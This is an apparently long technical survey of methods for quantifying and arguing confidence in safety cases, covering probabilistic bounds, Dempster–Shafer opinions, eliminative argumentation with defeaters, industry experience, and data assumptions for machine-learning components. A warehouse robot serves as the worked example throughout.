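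The correctness of the oracle and the correctness of the specification are both assumptions, and the expert assigns a probability to each combination of right and wrong. Littlewood and Wright model errors pessimistically, so a wrong oracle never reports a failure and every program passes verification against a wrong specification. They make one optimistic assumption, that the test inputs perfectly represent real use, which they call unrealistic but adopt for simplicity. This assumption is the one most like the robot's exchangeability, but the model treats it as certain and so doesn't show how much doubt about it would matter.

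In one of their examples, each line of support alone leaves a doubt of 0.12, and the two together leave 0.045. If the lines were independent and the doubts could be multiplied, the combined doubt would be 0.014.

Even 0.045 is probably too favourable. The manuscript's text describes errors in the oracle and the specification as positively related, but in the printed table of beliefs they are negatively related. The expert gives the oracle a 62% chance of being wrong if the specification is right, but only 29% if the specification is wrong. This is odd because testers usually derive the oracle from the specification. With a positive relation of the same size, the paper's formula gives a combined doubt of about 0.09. In another of its examples, where the relation is positive, doubts of 0.12 and 0.074 combine to 0.062, so adding verification to the tests removes only about a sixth of the doubt.

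A successful verification can even lower confidence. Suppose the oracle and the specification each have a 0.8 chance of being right, and are always right or wrong together. With the other settings from that example, the formula gives a doubt of 0.088 after the tests alone and 0.104 after the tests and a successful verification. Doubt rises because anything passes against a wrong specification, so a success is partly evidence that the specification is wrong. If it is, the oracle is wrong too, and the 4,602 tests are worthless.

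The second example involves testing alone. An expert's confidence in the claim falls from 0.996 to 0.668 after 17,921 tests without a failure. The expert had been nearly sure that the program fails about four times in 10,000 demands, which would satisfy the claim. At that rate, the tests should have produced about seven failures, so seeing none suggests that the oracle is broken. The expert also believes that the oracle and the specification tend to be wrong together, and that a program built to a wrong specification is probably very unreliable. The probability that both are wrong rises from 0.4% to 33%, which lowers confidence in the claim.

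Littlewood and Wright found such cases with numerical search tools, and they take no position on whether real experts hold beliefs like these. But the examples show that an assumption's probability shouldn't stay fixed as evidence that depends on it comes in. If the robot's scores looked suspiciously good for months, the engineers should check the position sensor before raising their confidence.

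### Passing confidence up an argument

A full safety case has many premises, so its writers need a rule for combining the premises' probabilities. For example, a case might have ten premises that must all be true, each with a probability of 0.95.

If ten premises each have a 0.95 probability of being true and are independent, the probability that all are true is 0.95 to the power of ten, or about 0.60. Without assuming independence, the probability that at least one is false is at most the sum of their individual probabilities of being false, which is 10 × 0.05, or 0.50. The probability that all ten are true is therefore at least 0.50. This limit is a Fréchet bound, which holds however the premises are related.

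The probability that all ten premises are true equals the lower bound of 0.50 if no two can be false together, and 0.95 if they are always true or false together. Several of the robot's premises depend on the same maintenance schedule, so the product probably understates confidence in all ten. High confidence is still hard to reach with many premises. To have 0.95 confidence that ten independent premises are all true, the engineers need about 0.995 confidence in each.

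*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) has an example about the misuse of an AI system in cyber attacks. The claim is that the developer takes the system out of service within a week if a new kind of attack makes it unsafe. For this to happen, monitoring must detect new attacks within a day, staff must update the safety case within five days, and they must take the system offline within a day after that. The estimated probabilities were 48%, 81% and 56%. Multiplying them gives about 22%, while adding the doubts gives 115%, which leaves a confidence of 0. The paper conjectures that high confidence in the lowest claims will be very hard to reach when they require judgements about uncertain future outcomes. Untestable statistical premises usually require such judgements.

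Bayesian networks let the analyst state how the premises are related instead of assuming either independence or the worst case. But the analyst must supply many more numbers. If a conclusion depends directly on ten true-or-false premises, its full conditional probability table has 1,024 rows.

A fourth approach, Dempster–Shafer theory, lets the analyst leave some belief uncommitted. An engineer might put 0.6 on the premise being true and 0.1 on it being false, and leave 0.3 uncommitted. Belief in the premise is then 0.6, and its plausibility is 0.9 (1 minus the belief that it is false). Jøsang's opinion triangle displays the same three quantities as belief, disbelief and uncertainty. This seems well suited to an untestable premise, since a single probability can hide the difference between "95% sure after years of experience" and "no idea". The difficulty is in combining opinions, because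 critics have questioned the original combination rule and the many proposed replacements can give different answers.

Nešić et al. (2021) describe the usual idea as accepting a claim once the calculated belief in it passes a threshold set in advance. It is therefore important that the calculation doesn't give a high number to a bad argument.

### The critique from NASA

Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway of NASA's Langley Research Center tested whether it does. They examined 12 techniques in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* (2016). Five techniques used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster–Shafer theory or something close to it, and one used weighted averages.

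They first tried to reproduce each technique's published example. Then they changed the example, often by making one input extreme, but kept its weights and rules where they could. This made it harder for a proponent to claim that they had misused the technique. They found implausible results for nine of the 12 techniques. Two others had no worked example to reproduce, and the last had an unsuitable one.

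Graydon and Holloway expanded one technique's example from two hazards to 21. With good evidence for every hazard, the safety claim scored 0.801 for sufficiency. When they made the evidence about one hazard very bad, with a sufficiency of 0.05, the score fell only to 0.765. The argument still passed the technique's acceptance test because the good evidence about the other hazards outweighed the bad evidence about this one.

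Next, they merged 19 of the well-supported hazards into one. The system and the evidence were the same, but the score dropped from 0.765 to 0.079. An analyst could therefore turn a rejected argument into an accepted one by splitting hazards more finely.

A third example concerns the assumption that the list of hazards is complete. In a paper by Zhao and colleagues, 85% confidence in completeness led to 89.5% confidence that the system was safe. When Graydon and Holloway raised confidence in completeness to 99.9%, confidence in safety rose only to 90.0%, and when they lowered it to 0.1%, confidence in safety was still 86.4%. A reader of that safety case would conclude that the assumption hardly mattered, but someone almost certain that the list is incomplete has little reason to believe the system is safe.

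They also looked for evidence that the techniques worked and found very little. One team had run an experiment with 31 master's students, but used it both to tune and to assess the technique. Another had surveyed 21 safety experts, and 13 agreed that the technique would make assessments more accurate, but this is evidence of their opinions more than of accuracy. Nobody had identified a trustworthy source for the input numbers, and few papers explained what decision should follow from the output.

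A counterexample shows that a technique can fail, but not how often it fails with ordinary inputs. Graydon and Holloway argue that the technique's proponents have to supply that evidence. They suggest checking whether different people get similar results for the same argument, whether different acceptable arguments for the same system give similar results, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. They do not claim that probability theory is wrong, or that no technique could work.

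### The reply by Bloomfield and Rushby

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby developed Assurance 2.0, a method for writing and reviewing safety cases. Bloomfield and Rushby (2022) argued that no single measurement could capture confidence, and calculated probabilities using products and sums of doubts. In December 2025 they stopped recommending either calculation for general use. The results got lower with every level of the argument, so confidence in the top claim was always very low, and the results hardly depended on what the argument was.

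Their new method starts from the reason why a claim has several subclaims. They apply the formulas to three subclaims with confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8:

| How the subclaims relate | Formula | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|
| All must be true, relation unknown | 1 minus the sum of the doubts | 0.55 |
| All must be true, and they are independent | Product of the confidences | 0.612 |
| Each builds on the one before | Product, with each confidence conditional on the earlier subclaims | 0.761 |
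| Each covers a separate share of the risk | Average, weighted by share | 0.865 |
| All remove the same doubts | The highest confidence | 0.9 |
| Each independently removes doubts about the whole claim | 1 minus the product of the doubts | 0.997 |

(The third row uses conditional confidences of 0.89 and 0.95 for the second and third subclaims, and the fourth uses shares of 50%, 30% and 20%.)

The product is therefore still right in some cases, including the AI example above, where each step happens only after the previous one succeeds. For complicated relations, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend building a Bayesian network by hand for that part of the argument.

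The choice of row is an assumption, often a statistical one. The same three numbers give a doubt of 0.45 in the first row and 0.003 in the last, and the choice between them depends on a judgement about whether the subclaims can fail together. Butler and Finelli's argument about independent programs also applies to this judgement, so no experiment could confirm it at high levels of confidence.

Bloomfield and Rushby make the judgement visible by putting the conditions for each step in a sideclaim and multiplying confidence in the step by confidence in the sideclaim. In their example, testing gives 95% confidence that a program has no unreachable code, and an automatic analysis of the code gives 90%. If the two methods are independent, the combined confidence is 99.5%. Multiplying by 90% confidence in the sideclaim that the methods are diverse and independent enough reduces this to about 89.5%.

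This is lower than the 95% from testing alone, which can't be right if the 95% was sound. Multiplying by the sideclaim's probability treats the claim as having no support when the sideclaim is false. But even if the two kinds of evidence overlap completely, the tests support the claim at 95%. Including those cases gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%. The lower figure is a safe minimum, but it would be a poor reason to leave out the second analysis.

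They reply to Graydon and Holloway that assessors should calculate confidence only after checking that the argument is logically sound and dealing with objections to it. An argument with terrible evidence about one of 21 hazards would fail that check, so assessors would not calculate confidence in it. Their formula gives 76.5% confidence in safety if assessors are 85% confident in the assumption that the hazard list is complete, and 89.9% if they are 99.9% confident. At 0.1%, the figure Graydon and Holloway used, it gives 0.09%, which is clearly better than 86.4%.

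The reply works less well for a premise that is doubtful but not terrible. If 19 of 20 equally weighted subclaims are at 0.99 and one is at 0.7, the average is about 0.976. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that most methods, including theirs, are not very sensitive to one subclaim among many. They rely on assessors to notice the weak one, either in the logical check or in the individual numbers. That is reasonable for a failed test, but the weakness of an untestable premise may not show, because an assessor who has overlooked the danger will also give the premise a high number.

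They call the objection about splitting hazards contrived, because the subclaims in a good argument follow natural divisions. Their own weights provide a stronger answer. If a hazard with half the risk is split into ten parts, and each part gets a twentieth of the risk, the weighted average stays the same. Splitting distorts the average when every hazard gets equal weight. But someone still has to judge each hazard's share of the risk, and for hazards that have never occurred, that share is another number without data behind it.

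Bloomfield and Rushby support the method with derivations and small examples. They report no trial with assessors, so Graydon and Holloway's request for evidence of accuracy has not been met. Bloomfield and Rushby present the numbers as an extra tool, mainly for comparing arguments and deciding where more work would help. Assessors or subject experts still assign the probability of each assumption. Some of these estimates may be purely subjective. Others may draw on historical experience or reliability data, and those assumptions should perhaps become arguments of their own.

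### The 2026 proposal

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) return to GSN and Jøsang's three quantities in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*. They assign an opinion to each element of a diagram and a rule for combining opinions to each link. The semantics is "compositional" because the result for the whole diagram follows from these parts. Each link carries one judgement of how strongly to believe the conclusion if the premise is true, and another for if the premise is false.

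They offer two ways to handle a GSN assumption, A. The safety case's writers can leave A as a condition, so that the safety case concludes "the robot is safe if A" and every broader goal above has the same condition. Or they can "consume" A by stating an opinion about whether it is true and about how safe the robot is if it is false, which gives an opinion about safety without the condition. This second way is a more general form of the basic bound that also allows for "don't know". A consumed assumption is marked so that nobody discounts for it twice.

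The first option is often better for an untestable premise because it separates the guarantee, which is based on mathematics and data, from the belief in A, which may have very little support. A reviewer who disagrees about A can then substitute a different probability.

The second option also contains a less obvious assumption. To turn an opinion into a single probability, the analyst needs a base rate, which is the probability to use when there is no evidence. Herd and colleagues say that people often set it to 0.5. A premise about which nobody knows anything would then be treated as equally likely to be true or false, although no evidence supports choosing 0.5 either.

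In their worked example, they vary the opinion about one assumption and track confidence in the top goal, which falls as belief in the assumption falls, as it should. But the example omits the case that matters most here, an engineer who has no evidence about future floor conditions. They label one of the three settings "full uncertainty" but give it the values for total disbelief, which would mean the engineer is convinced that conditions will be bad. The method's main attraction is that it can distinguish a lack of evidence from disbelief.

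The rules for combining opinions also require that the opinions rest on evidence that doesn't overlap. Herd and colleagues say that practice often violates this, for instance when several measurements use the same dataset or AI model. The same 999 calibration runs could easily support several claims about the robot. Herd and colleagues add that larger arguments need more judgements, that the method still needs a lot of expert work, and that few practitioners use quantitative methods.

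### Does the number make a premise better founded?

The calculation adds no evidence for the assumption. The robot's engineers still have only a maintenance schedule, a test on past scores and an argument that nothing else important would change. They supplied the probability of 0.95 themselves, and the formulas can show only what follows from it.

The basic bound can still be useful. It showed that ten times as many calibration runs would hardly help, while limiting the damage when the assumption is false would help a lot. Neither conclusion requires 0.95 to be exactly right. The bound is 0.109 with a probability of 0.9 and 0.020 with 0.99, and in both cases doubt about the assumption contributes more to the bound than the guarantee does. Reporting the range from 0.020 to 0.109 would also be more honest than reporting 0.0595, which looks like a measurement.

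The engineers can also work backwards from the highest acceptable total failure probability, t. To keep the bound at or below t, P(A) must be at least (1 − t)/(1 − e). With t at 0.02 and e at 0.01, that is about 0.99. The engineers could then state in the safety case that the decision to run the robot requires 99% confidence in A, and let the reviewer decide whether the reasons for A justify that much confidence. This seems better than asking the writers to estimate P(A), since people who want the robot in service have a reason to choose a high number.

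Looking for a number does sometimes lead to better support for the premise. If the engineers look up 60 similar warehouses and find that errors more than doubled without warning in three of them, the premise now rests partly on data and partly on a new premise, that their warehouse resembles the other 60. But the added support comes from the records, which would have been just as useful to engineers who never wrote down a probability.

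## From 2012: building confidence by removing reasons for doubt

The robot's engineers could also describe their confidence without a probability, by listing their reasons for doubting the error bound and recording which ones they have dealt with. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein proposed this approach at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute in *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), and by 2015 they were calling it eliminative argumentation. In this approach, a defeater is a stated reason why a claim, an item of evidence or an inference might fail. Confidence in a claim grows as engineers identify its defeaters and show that they are false.

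The approach draws on two older ideas. One is eliminative induction, which goes back to Francis Bacon in 1620. Bacon distrusted general rules that rest on a list of favourable cases. He thought a rule gains support from holding in many different circumstances, and that a single counterexample refutes it. In the twentieth century the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen turned this into a system for scoring a rule's support. *Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) describes his example, von Frisch's research into whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on a blue card and then varied the shape, the smell and other features, in case something besides colour was bringing the bees back. In Cohen's system, changing the smell could raise the score, but repeating the same trial a hundred times would not.

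The other idea is defeasible reasoning, which supports a conclusion with good grounds but allows further information to overturn it. Goodenough and colleagues write its form as "if E then (usually) C unless R, S, T, …". The list ends in dots because nobody can complete it. These exceptions, called defeaters, bring back Toulmin's rebuttals, which basic GSN had left out.

### Three kinds of defeater

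Goodenough and colleagues explain the kinds with Toulmin's argument that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda.

A rebutting defeater is a reason why the claim is false. For example, if Harry has renounced his citizenship, he is not British, wherever he was born.

An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence. If the argument is that Harry is British because he was born in Bermuda, an example is that he was perhaps born in London. He may well be British, but the argument no longer supports that conclusion.

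An undercutting defeater challenges an inference by describing a situation in which the evidence is true but the claim may be false. If both of Harry's parents were foreigners without settled status in Bermuda, being born there did not make him British. He could have become British later by living in the United Kingdom, so the claim is unsupported but not refuted. Toulmin called this exception a rebuttal, but in the newer terms it is an undercutting defeater.

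### A score that is not a probability

If engineers have identified n defeaters and removed i of them, the claim has a Baconian score of i|n, read as "i out of n". Goodenough and colleagues call this a Baconian probability, but it doesn't follow the rules of ordinary probability. A score of 0|4 means that no defeaters have been removed yet, not that the claim is impossible, as a probability of 0 would mean. The score 2|4 also doesn't reduce to 1|2, because 2|4 leaves two defeaters and 1|2 leaves one.

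Goodenough and colleagues compare the two measures on a small program with four blocks of code. The claim is that no block contains an error so gross that any run of the block would reveal it. Suppose each block has a one in 1,000 chance of such an error. Before testing, the probability that the program has none is then 0.999⁴, or 0.996. A successful test that runs three of the blocks raises it only to 0.999. The score, which counts one doubt per block, goes from 0|4 to 3|4. They find the score more informative because it shows what the engineers learned from the test.

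The score also doesn't always reflect additional evidence. If a defeater is that the system would fail more than once in 15,000 tests, then 15,000 successes remove it, and another 15,000 don't change the score. The claim itself can still be statistical. Engineers can claim that a system is safe with 99.99% probability and use the score to record how many doubts about that claim they have removed. The robot's error bound, with its 0.01 miss rate, is a claim of this type.

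### An example: the keypad of a medical device

*Eliminative Induction*, a short 2013 paper by Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein, applies the method to a keypad for entering a medical device's settings. The broad claim is that the designers have dealt with entry errors caused by the keypad. Three rebutting defeaters are that users press two keys at once, that different users read the markings differently, and that one press registers twice. An undercutting defeater is that somebody missed a relevant design error.

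They then develop the part about the markings:

1. The claim is that the keypad markings are unambiguous. It has two rebutting defeaters: experts might find ambiguities in the design, and users might make errors because of them.
2. Against the doubt about the design, the evidence is a review that found no ambiguities. This evidence has an undermining defeater, that the reviewers looked at an old design.
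3. The inference from the review to the claim has an undercutting defeater, that the review process was poor. The answer is that the reviewers followed accepted practice, which the writers accept without further argument.
4. Against the doubt about users, the evidence is a set of logs with no user errors. Its undermining defeater is that the logs are inaccurate.
5. The inference from the logs to the claim has three undercutting defeaters: there were too few trials, the users were atypical, or the conditions of use were atypical.

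That makes eight defeaters, but the two in step 1 don't count towards the score because the more specific ones in the later steps have replaced them. In the example, the writers have removed four of the remaining six, so the score is 4|6.

The remaining doubts are about atypical users and atypical conditions. Both concern whether the trials resemble later use, and the robot's engineers have to assume the same about their calibration runs. Goodenough and colleagues treat both doubts as work still to do. A survey of likely customers would help, but it could not cover everyone who will use the device.

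Each answer to a doubt can be doubted in turn, without end. Goodenough and colleagues admit that this disturbs most people new to the method. They reply that any safety case can be revised when new information arrives, and that engineers always stop somewhere. In their diagrams, a shaded circle marks each place where the safety case's writers decided that no further doubt was credible, and a reviewer can disagree with that decision.

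### The robot's error bound

In this style, the robot's claim is that the next run's position error exceeds the 30-centimetre clearance with a probability of at most 0.01. The evidence is the list of 999 calibration scores, which gave a bound of 12 centimetres. The engineers write down one defeater of each kind:

| Kind | Defeater | Response | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebutting | A drive wheel is bent, which would push the error past 30 centimetres in most runs | A mechanic inspects the wheels before the run | Removed |
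| Undermining | Some calibration runs were also in the training data, so their scores are too small | The engineers compare the two lists of runs and find no overlap | Removed |
| Undercutting | Future runs differ from the calibration runs by more than the clearance can absorb | Wheel trials, inspections and a rule about floor work | Reduced |

A bent wheel would make the claim false. If future runs simply differed from past ones, the claim would be unsupported but could still be true, since a new floor might give the robot a better grip and smaller errors.

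The engineers split the undercutting defeater into doubts about worn wheels, a new floor and any other change. The wheel trial and the rule that parks the robot after floor work remove the first two doubts. The engineers can also name and address other changes, such as heavier boxes, a software update or a cold winter. Each one they address reduces the third doubt but never removes it, because it covers whatever the list leaves out. This doubt corresponds to the row of dots in the formula for defeasible reasoning. No test on the recorded runs can remove it either. With the doubts about the bent wheel, the training data, worn wheels and the new floor removed, the score is 4|5.

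How much engineers can reduce a doubt of this kind depends on whether they can measure what the doubt is about. *Using a Perfect Argument in an Imperfect World* (Goodenough and Weinstock, 2015) considers safety cases that rely on a mathematical proof about a model. These cases need an "inference to reality", the step from what is true in the model to what is true of the system. A mismatch between the real system and the model or its assumed environment undercuts this step.

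Their simplest example is a triangle with sides of 3 and 4 and a right angle between them. On paper, the third side is exactly 5. The claim is that the third side of a physical triangle is within 0.02 of 5, with 99% confidence. Suppose somebody has measured the two sides to within 0.02 and the angle to within one degree, each with 99% confidence. The third side is then known only to within about 0.05 with 99% confidence, so the claim is not justified even though the proof is perfect. Most of the uncertainty comes from the angle, so measuring the angle more precisely would help most.

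The ranking rule behind the robot's error bound is also mathematically proven, but applying it to the real robot depends on assuming exchangeability. For wheel wear, the engineers can do a calculation like the one for the triangle, because the trial gave them a factor of 1.5 to compare with the 2.5 that the clearance allows. They have no such figures for changes nobody has thought of.

### When a defeater cannot be eliminated

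The 2012 report describes a system that occasionally fails at low temperatures, so the claim "the system works reliably" is no longer true. According to Goodenough and colleagues, the engineers must either fix the system or narrow the claim by telling users not to operate it below freezing.

The rule about floor work narrows the claim about the robot to runs on the floor where the calibration took place.

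Narrowing the claim works badly for the doubt about other changes. The engineers could add "provided that nothing else important changes", but that would turn the defeater back into an assumption. They also can't repair a fault they can't name, but they can make the system more tolerant of errors. If they widened the aisles to give 60 centimetres of clearance, an unforeseen change would have to multiply the errors by more than five before it affected the claim.

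The cold-weather example also differs from the robot's problem because the failure has already happened. The score records a doubt that may or may not be true as unremoved, and the 2013 paper leaves the writers to decide whether it deserves more work. If they knowingly accept it and give a reason, it becomes a residual doubt. *Eliminative Induction* uses that term more loosely, for any doubt that remains.

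Goodenough (2015), in *Confidence About Evidence and Its Role in an Argument*, added some options for handling evidence that contradicts a claim. Engineers can show that the evidence is mistaken. They can also accept it and have less confidence in the claim, by adding a defeater or reopening one they had removed. If the evidence fits a defeater that was already open, they can leave the argument as it is. This last option seems risky for a defeater as broad as "something else changes", because almost any accident would fit it. The engineers should at least give the newly discovered change its own defeater.

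*Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) describes eliminative argumentation as a "contrary approach". Assurance 2.0 mainly uses defeaters to record doubts about a positive argument.

### Two objections to counting doubts

The score depends on how the writers divide up their doubts. In an example from Goodenough and colleagues, a program with four blocks has two possible routes, one through blocks 1, 2 and 4 and the other through blocks 1, 3 and 4. A successful test of the route through block 2 gives 3|4 if the writers list one doubt per block, and 1|2 if they list one per route. Goodenough and colleagues respond that one doubt remains either way, that nobody should compare such scores, and that readers should look at the remaining doubts rather than the total.

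This is sensible advice. If the robot has four wheels and the engineers list the wear on each one separately, the score rises from 4|5 to 7|8, although they have learned nothing. But the number of remaining doubts also depends on the wording. The keypad case had two, which another writer might have combined as "the trials did not represent real use". Reviewers therefore have to read the remaining doubts, not just count them.

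Graydon adds that two honest analysts can list different numbers of defeaters for the same uncertainty. The problem gets worse if somebody turns the count into a probability. He describes a proposal by Duan and others to use the numbers of removed and remaining defeaters as the two parameters of a beta distribution, a standard way to represent uncertainty about a probability. Listing the four wheels separately would raise that distribution's mean from 0.80 to 0.875.

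The count also gives equal weight to serious and minor doubts. Graydon imagines two doubts about a software test report. The testers may have tested the wrong version, or a random memory fault may have corrupted the report in the word processor. Removing either doubt gives 1|2, although testing the wrong version is obviously the more serious worry.

Goodenough and colleagues acknowledged this problem in 2012, writing that defeaters are not all equally likely and that they were studying how to allow for it. According to Graydon, they later argued that weights were not essential, because a developer would not list trivial doubts just to raise the score by removing them. That answer deals with the memory fault, but not with doubts that all belong in the safety case and still differ greatly. Suppose one team has removed every doubt about the robot except the possible overlap with the training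 data, and another has removed every doubt except unforeseen changes. Both teams score 4|5, even though the first could settle its remaining doubt in an afternoon and nobody can settle the second team's.

Cohen's original score didn't have this weakness, because it was a rank. For each field of research, he put the tests in order, starting with the variables most likely to refute a hypothesis. Each test also varied everything the earlier tests had varied. A hypothesis that passed test 3 had therefore also passed tests 1 and 2, and had more support than a similar hypothesis that had passed only those two. The ranks did not measure how much more, and Cohen rejected comparisons between fields.

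Graydon argues that Goodenough and colleagues lost this justification when they dropped the order and counted defeaters instead. He thinks the count might still be useful, but he knew of no study showing this and recommended renaming it. His objection is to the number, so a safety case can still list the doubts and the reasons for dismissing them without giving a score, much as Hawkins and colleagues did with assurance deficits.

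### BlackBerry QNX's 2018 certification

BlackBerry QNX makes an operating system that it certifies against safety standards for cars and other equipment. *Experience with Assurance Case Preparation* (Hobbs, 2019) is the company's own account of using defeaters. Between 2010 and 2016, the company wrote six safety cases for the product, each with a GSN argument for the auditors and a Bayesian network for its own safety engineers. All six satisfied the auditors. For the 2018 certification, the company added defeaters to GSN and dropped the Bayesian network.

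Hobbs reports that the new safety case uncovered more than twenty problems the earlier ones had missed. The company fixed some at once. Others needed changes to its processes, and it sent the certification body, TÜV Rheinland, thirteen requests with plans for fixing problems it could not solve immediately.

In one case, programmers had to publish the results of an automatic source code check whenever they submitted a change for review. When the safety engineers had previously asked whether people followed this rule, the programmers had said yes, and an audit of random samples had supported their answer. This time the engineers asked whether anybody could think of an occasion when someone had not followed it. Some programmers answered that when a reviewer asked for corrections, the author did not always publish new results with the corrected version. They had been worried about this for some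 time but had no way to report such a small concern.

Another doubt is more like the one in the robot example. The company introduces faults into the core of the operating system to test how it handles them, and the engineers asked whether these faults resemble the random errors that occur in the field. They could not remove this doubt completely because the tests were not truly representative, but the company took steps to make them more realistic.

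This is one company's report on itself, without a comparison group. The 2018 team may have found more because it worked harder or because the company had more experience by then. Hobbs concedes that ordinary audits could have found all the problems he describes, although they had not. Much of the benefit may have come from changing the question, which engineers can do without drawing a diagram. The question also works best when somebody already knows the answer, as the programmers who had seen the missing check results did. Nobody at the warehouse has seen next month's runs. Researchers did not begin testing how well people find such unstated doubts until 2023.

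### Confidence that changes as evidence arrives

A safety case with a fixed list of removed doubts soon goes out of date. In *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation*, Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues (2023) proposed a pattern that also shows which evidence is still missing and how much it would help. They use the term "resolving" a defeater instead of eliminating it, because engineers can often only reduce a doubt to a level they are willing to accept.

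The pattern starts with a defeater and lists the evidence or claims that could answer it. One or more rules then assign each combination a confidence level of unknown, low, moderate or high. In a small example, the defeater is that a sorting program has a defect. Code inspection and tests together give moderate confidence that it has none, and adding a formal proof would give high confidence. The diagram marks the proof as unavailable, so a reader can see that confidence is currently moderate and that the proof would raise it.

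The larger example comes from air traffic control. Controllers give each aircraft a code, which the software uses to identify it on radar. If two aircraft in the same airspace share a code, the software might display one aircraft's altitude as the other's. The claim is that no two aircraft in the same airspace share a code for longer than a tolerable number of seconds. One defeater is that an aircraft arrives from another airspace with a code already in use.

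The answer to this defeater is that the system detects duplicates in time and that somebody then resolves them. Software tests, simulations and past field data support the claim about detection. The simulations have two undermining defeaters of their own:

- **The simulation models may not match the real system.** Diemert and colleagues leave this doubt open.
- **The simulations may not have covered enough operating conditions.** Scripts based on real operations give only low confidence that they did. An analysis showing that the scripts also cover the known hazardous situations would raise this to high, but it isn't available yet.

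The low confidence about operating conditions also affects the claims that depend on it, so the engineers can't have high confidence that the system detects duplicates in time, or that they have resolved the doubt about arriving aircraft. The example draws on experience with a safety case that Raytheon Canada prepared for Nav Canada, Canada's air navigation service, but it is only an illustrative fragment.

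The pattern partly answers the objection about weights, because its rules can give more credit to a proof than to a test. Within a single defeater, it restores something like Cohen's ranking, since each higher level can require everything below it plus something new. But the levels come from engineering judgement. Diemert and colleagues say that combining different degrees of confidence is still a research problem, and that a rule has to allow for remaining doubt because real systems almost always have some. They also concede that listing doubts shifts the question from whether the narrower claims support the broader one to whether the writers have found all the doubts.

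The robot's engineers could apply the pattern to the doubt about unforeseen changes. Maintenance records and the wheel trial might give low confidence that no such change will matter, and a year of runs in several seasons without unexplained errors might raise it to moderate. An unexplained 25-centimetre error would be contrary evidence and would lower confidence again, even if the robot hit nothing. A rule leading to high confidence would be hard to justify, because all the evidence the engineers can collect comes from earlier runs.

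## From 2019: what safety cases for machine learning assume about data

Earlier runs matter even more when a system has learned from them. Testers check ordinary software against a written specification, but developers of a learned component mostly supply examples instead, so a gap in the data can cause a fault and also keep the tests from finding it. *Towards a Safety Argument for Autonomous Systems that Use Machine Learning* (Allsopp, Smith and colleagues, 2019) presents early work for Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory on the types of safety argument such systems would need.

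Safety cases for learned components commonly depend on four statistical premises:

- **The data are representative** of the conditions in which the system will operate.
- **The labels are correct.** A label is the right answer attached to an example, such as "stop sign" for a photograph. For the robot's world model, it is the position that the sensors recorded.
- **The expected pattern of use is known.** Engineers call this pattern the operational profile. It gives the probability that each possible input will be the next one.
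- **The tests are independent,** so one result does not change the probability of another.

In *Addressing Uncertainty in the Safety Assurance of Machine Learning*, a talk based on an article he wrote with Benjamin Herd, Burton (2023) explains why these premises are hard to avoid. Developers can't test a model on every input to show that it always behaves safely, so they aim for a high enough probability of safe behaviour over the inputs they expect. They can't measure this probability directly, so they measure properties such as precision (the share of reported detections that are right) on a finite sample. The safety case then depends on whether the sample represents the expected inputs and whether the measured properties represent safety.

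Burton finds uncertainty in the specification, the model's performance and the safety argument itself. He uses Hawkins and colleagues' assurance claim points to examine the argument's context, inference and evidence. For a pedestrian detector, the context may be wrong because nobody has agreed on what counts as a pedestrian. The inference may be incomplete because the developers have not found every cause of failure. The evidence may mislead because test results differ from performance on the road. He rates uncertainty about the assumptions used to extrapolate from tests as more severe than uncertainty about the statistical confidence of the results.

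He also describes a "specification paradox". Developers often choose machine learning because they can't fully specify the task, but a safety case has to state the conditions under which the system is safe. If they use the same data to define those conditions and to test the system, the tests can't reveal what the data left out.

### AMLAS: arguing for the data

The University of York's method, AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), requires developers to argue that their data are good enough. Its six stages cover scope, safety requirements, data, training, verification and deployment (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems*, 2025). Each stage has a GSN pattern, a partly blank argument that developers complete for their own system.

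The worked example is a stop-sign detector for a self-driving car. It must detect any stop sign on the car's route in 95% of the video frames taken within 80 metres of the sign. The developers translate this and two other safety requirements into a minimum score on a standard accuracy measure. They also list the conditions in which the detector must reach that score, including rain, fog, glare and damaged signs.

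The data pattern contains four claims:

| Claim | Meaning | Evidence in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance | The data resemble what the system will encounter | The camera that took the images performs much like the car's camera |
| Accuracy | Errors in collecting and labelling the data are within limits | Trained staff drew boxes around the signs, and somebody checked a random sample |
| Balance | Each class has enough examples | The developers merged rare wildlife warnings into one class |
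| Completeness | The data cover the listed conditions | The developers added synthetic images because too few showed heavy rain |

These claims are goals, so the developers must support them and can't just write "the data are representative" in an assumption oval. Some of the support is weak, because the car will drive in Britain but the images come from Germany. The developers remove images of signs that Britain doesn't use, but the remaining images show streets where cars drive on the right.

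The patterns also leave assumptions in place. In the scoping pattern, an oval states the assumption that the wider safety process has identified the right requirements for the learned component. Other assumptions, such as the description of the operating environment, are less visible because they are in context boxes. The claim of completeness depends on the list of conditions. The example's list allows 1,728 combinations of weather, light, obscured signs and damage but has no entry for snow, so a dataset could cover every combination without including a snowy image. Paterson and colleagues acknowledge that a complete description of an open environment is very hard to write. They suggest that context boxes may need confidence arguments, but omit these to keep the patterns clear.

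The expected pattern of use is not one of the four data claims. The example requires equal numbers of images for each kind of road sign, and AMLAS encourages testers to over-represent difficult cases. This is a good way to find faults, but it makes the failure rate in the tests differ from the rate on the road. Suppose a detector misses 10% of signs in fog and 1% otherwise. It misses 5.5% of signs in a test where half the images show fog, but only 1.45% on the road if 5% of driving is in fog. Developers need to know how often fog occurs to calculate the second figure. At the deployment stage, AMLAS has them keep a log of their assumptions about future inputs.

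Independence between frames matters for the 95% requirement. If the detector misses each frame independently with a probability of 0.05, the probability of missing a sign in 20 frames in a row is about 1 in 10^26. But if ivy covers the sign, the detector may miss it in every frame. If the 95% is an average over many signs, a detector could meet the requirement and still miss one sign in 20 in every frame.

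The measured score is also uncertain. Herd and Burton (2024) found in experiments that single figures for common measures tend to overestimate a model's performance (*Can you trust your ML metrics?*). Paterson and colleagues say that one of the open questions is how to justify the data criteria from a safety perspective.

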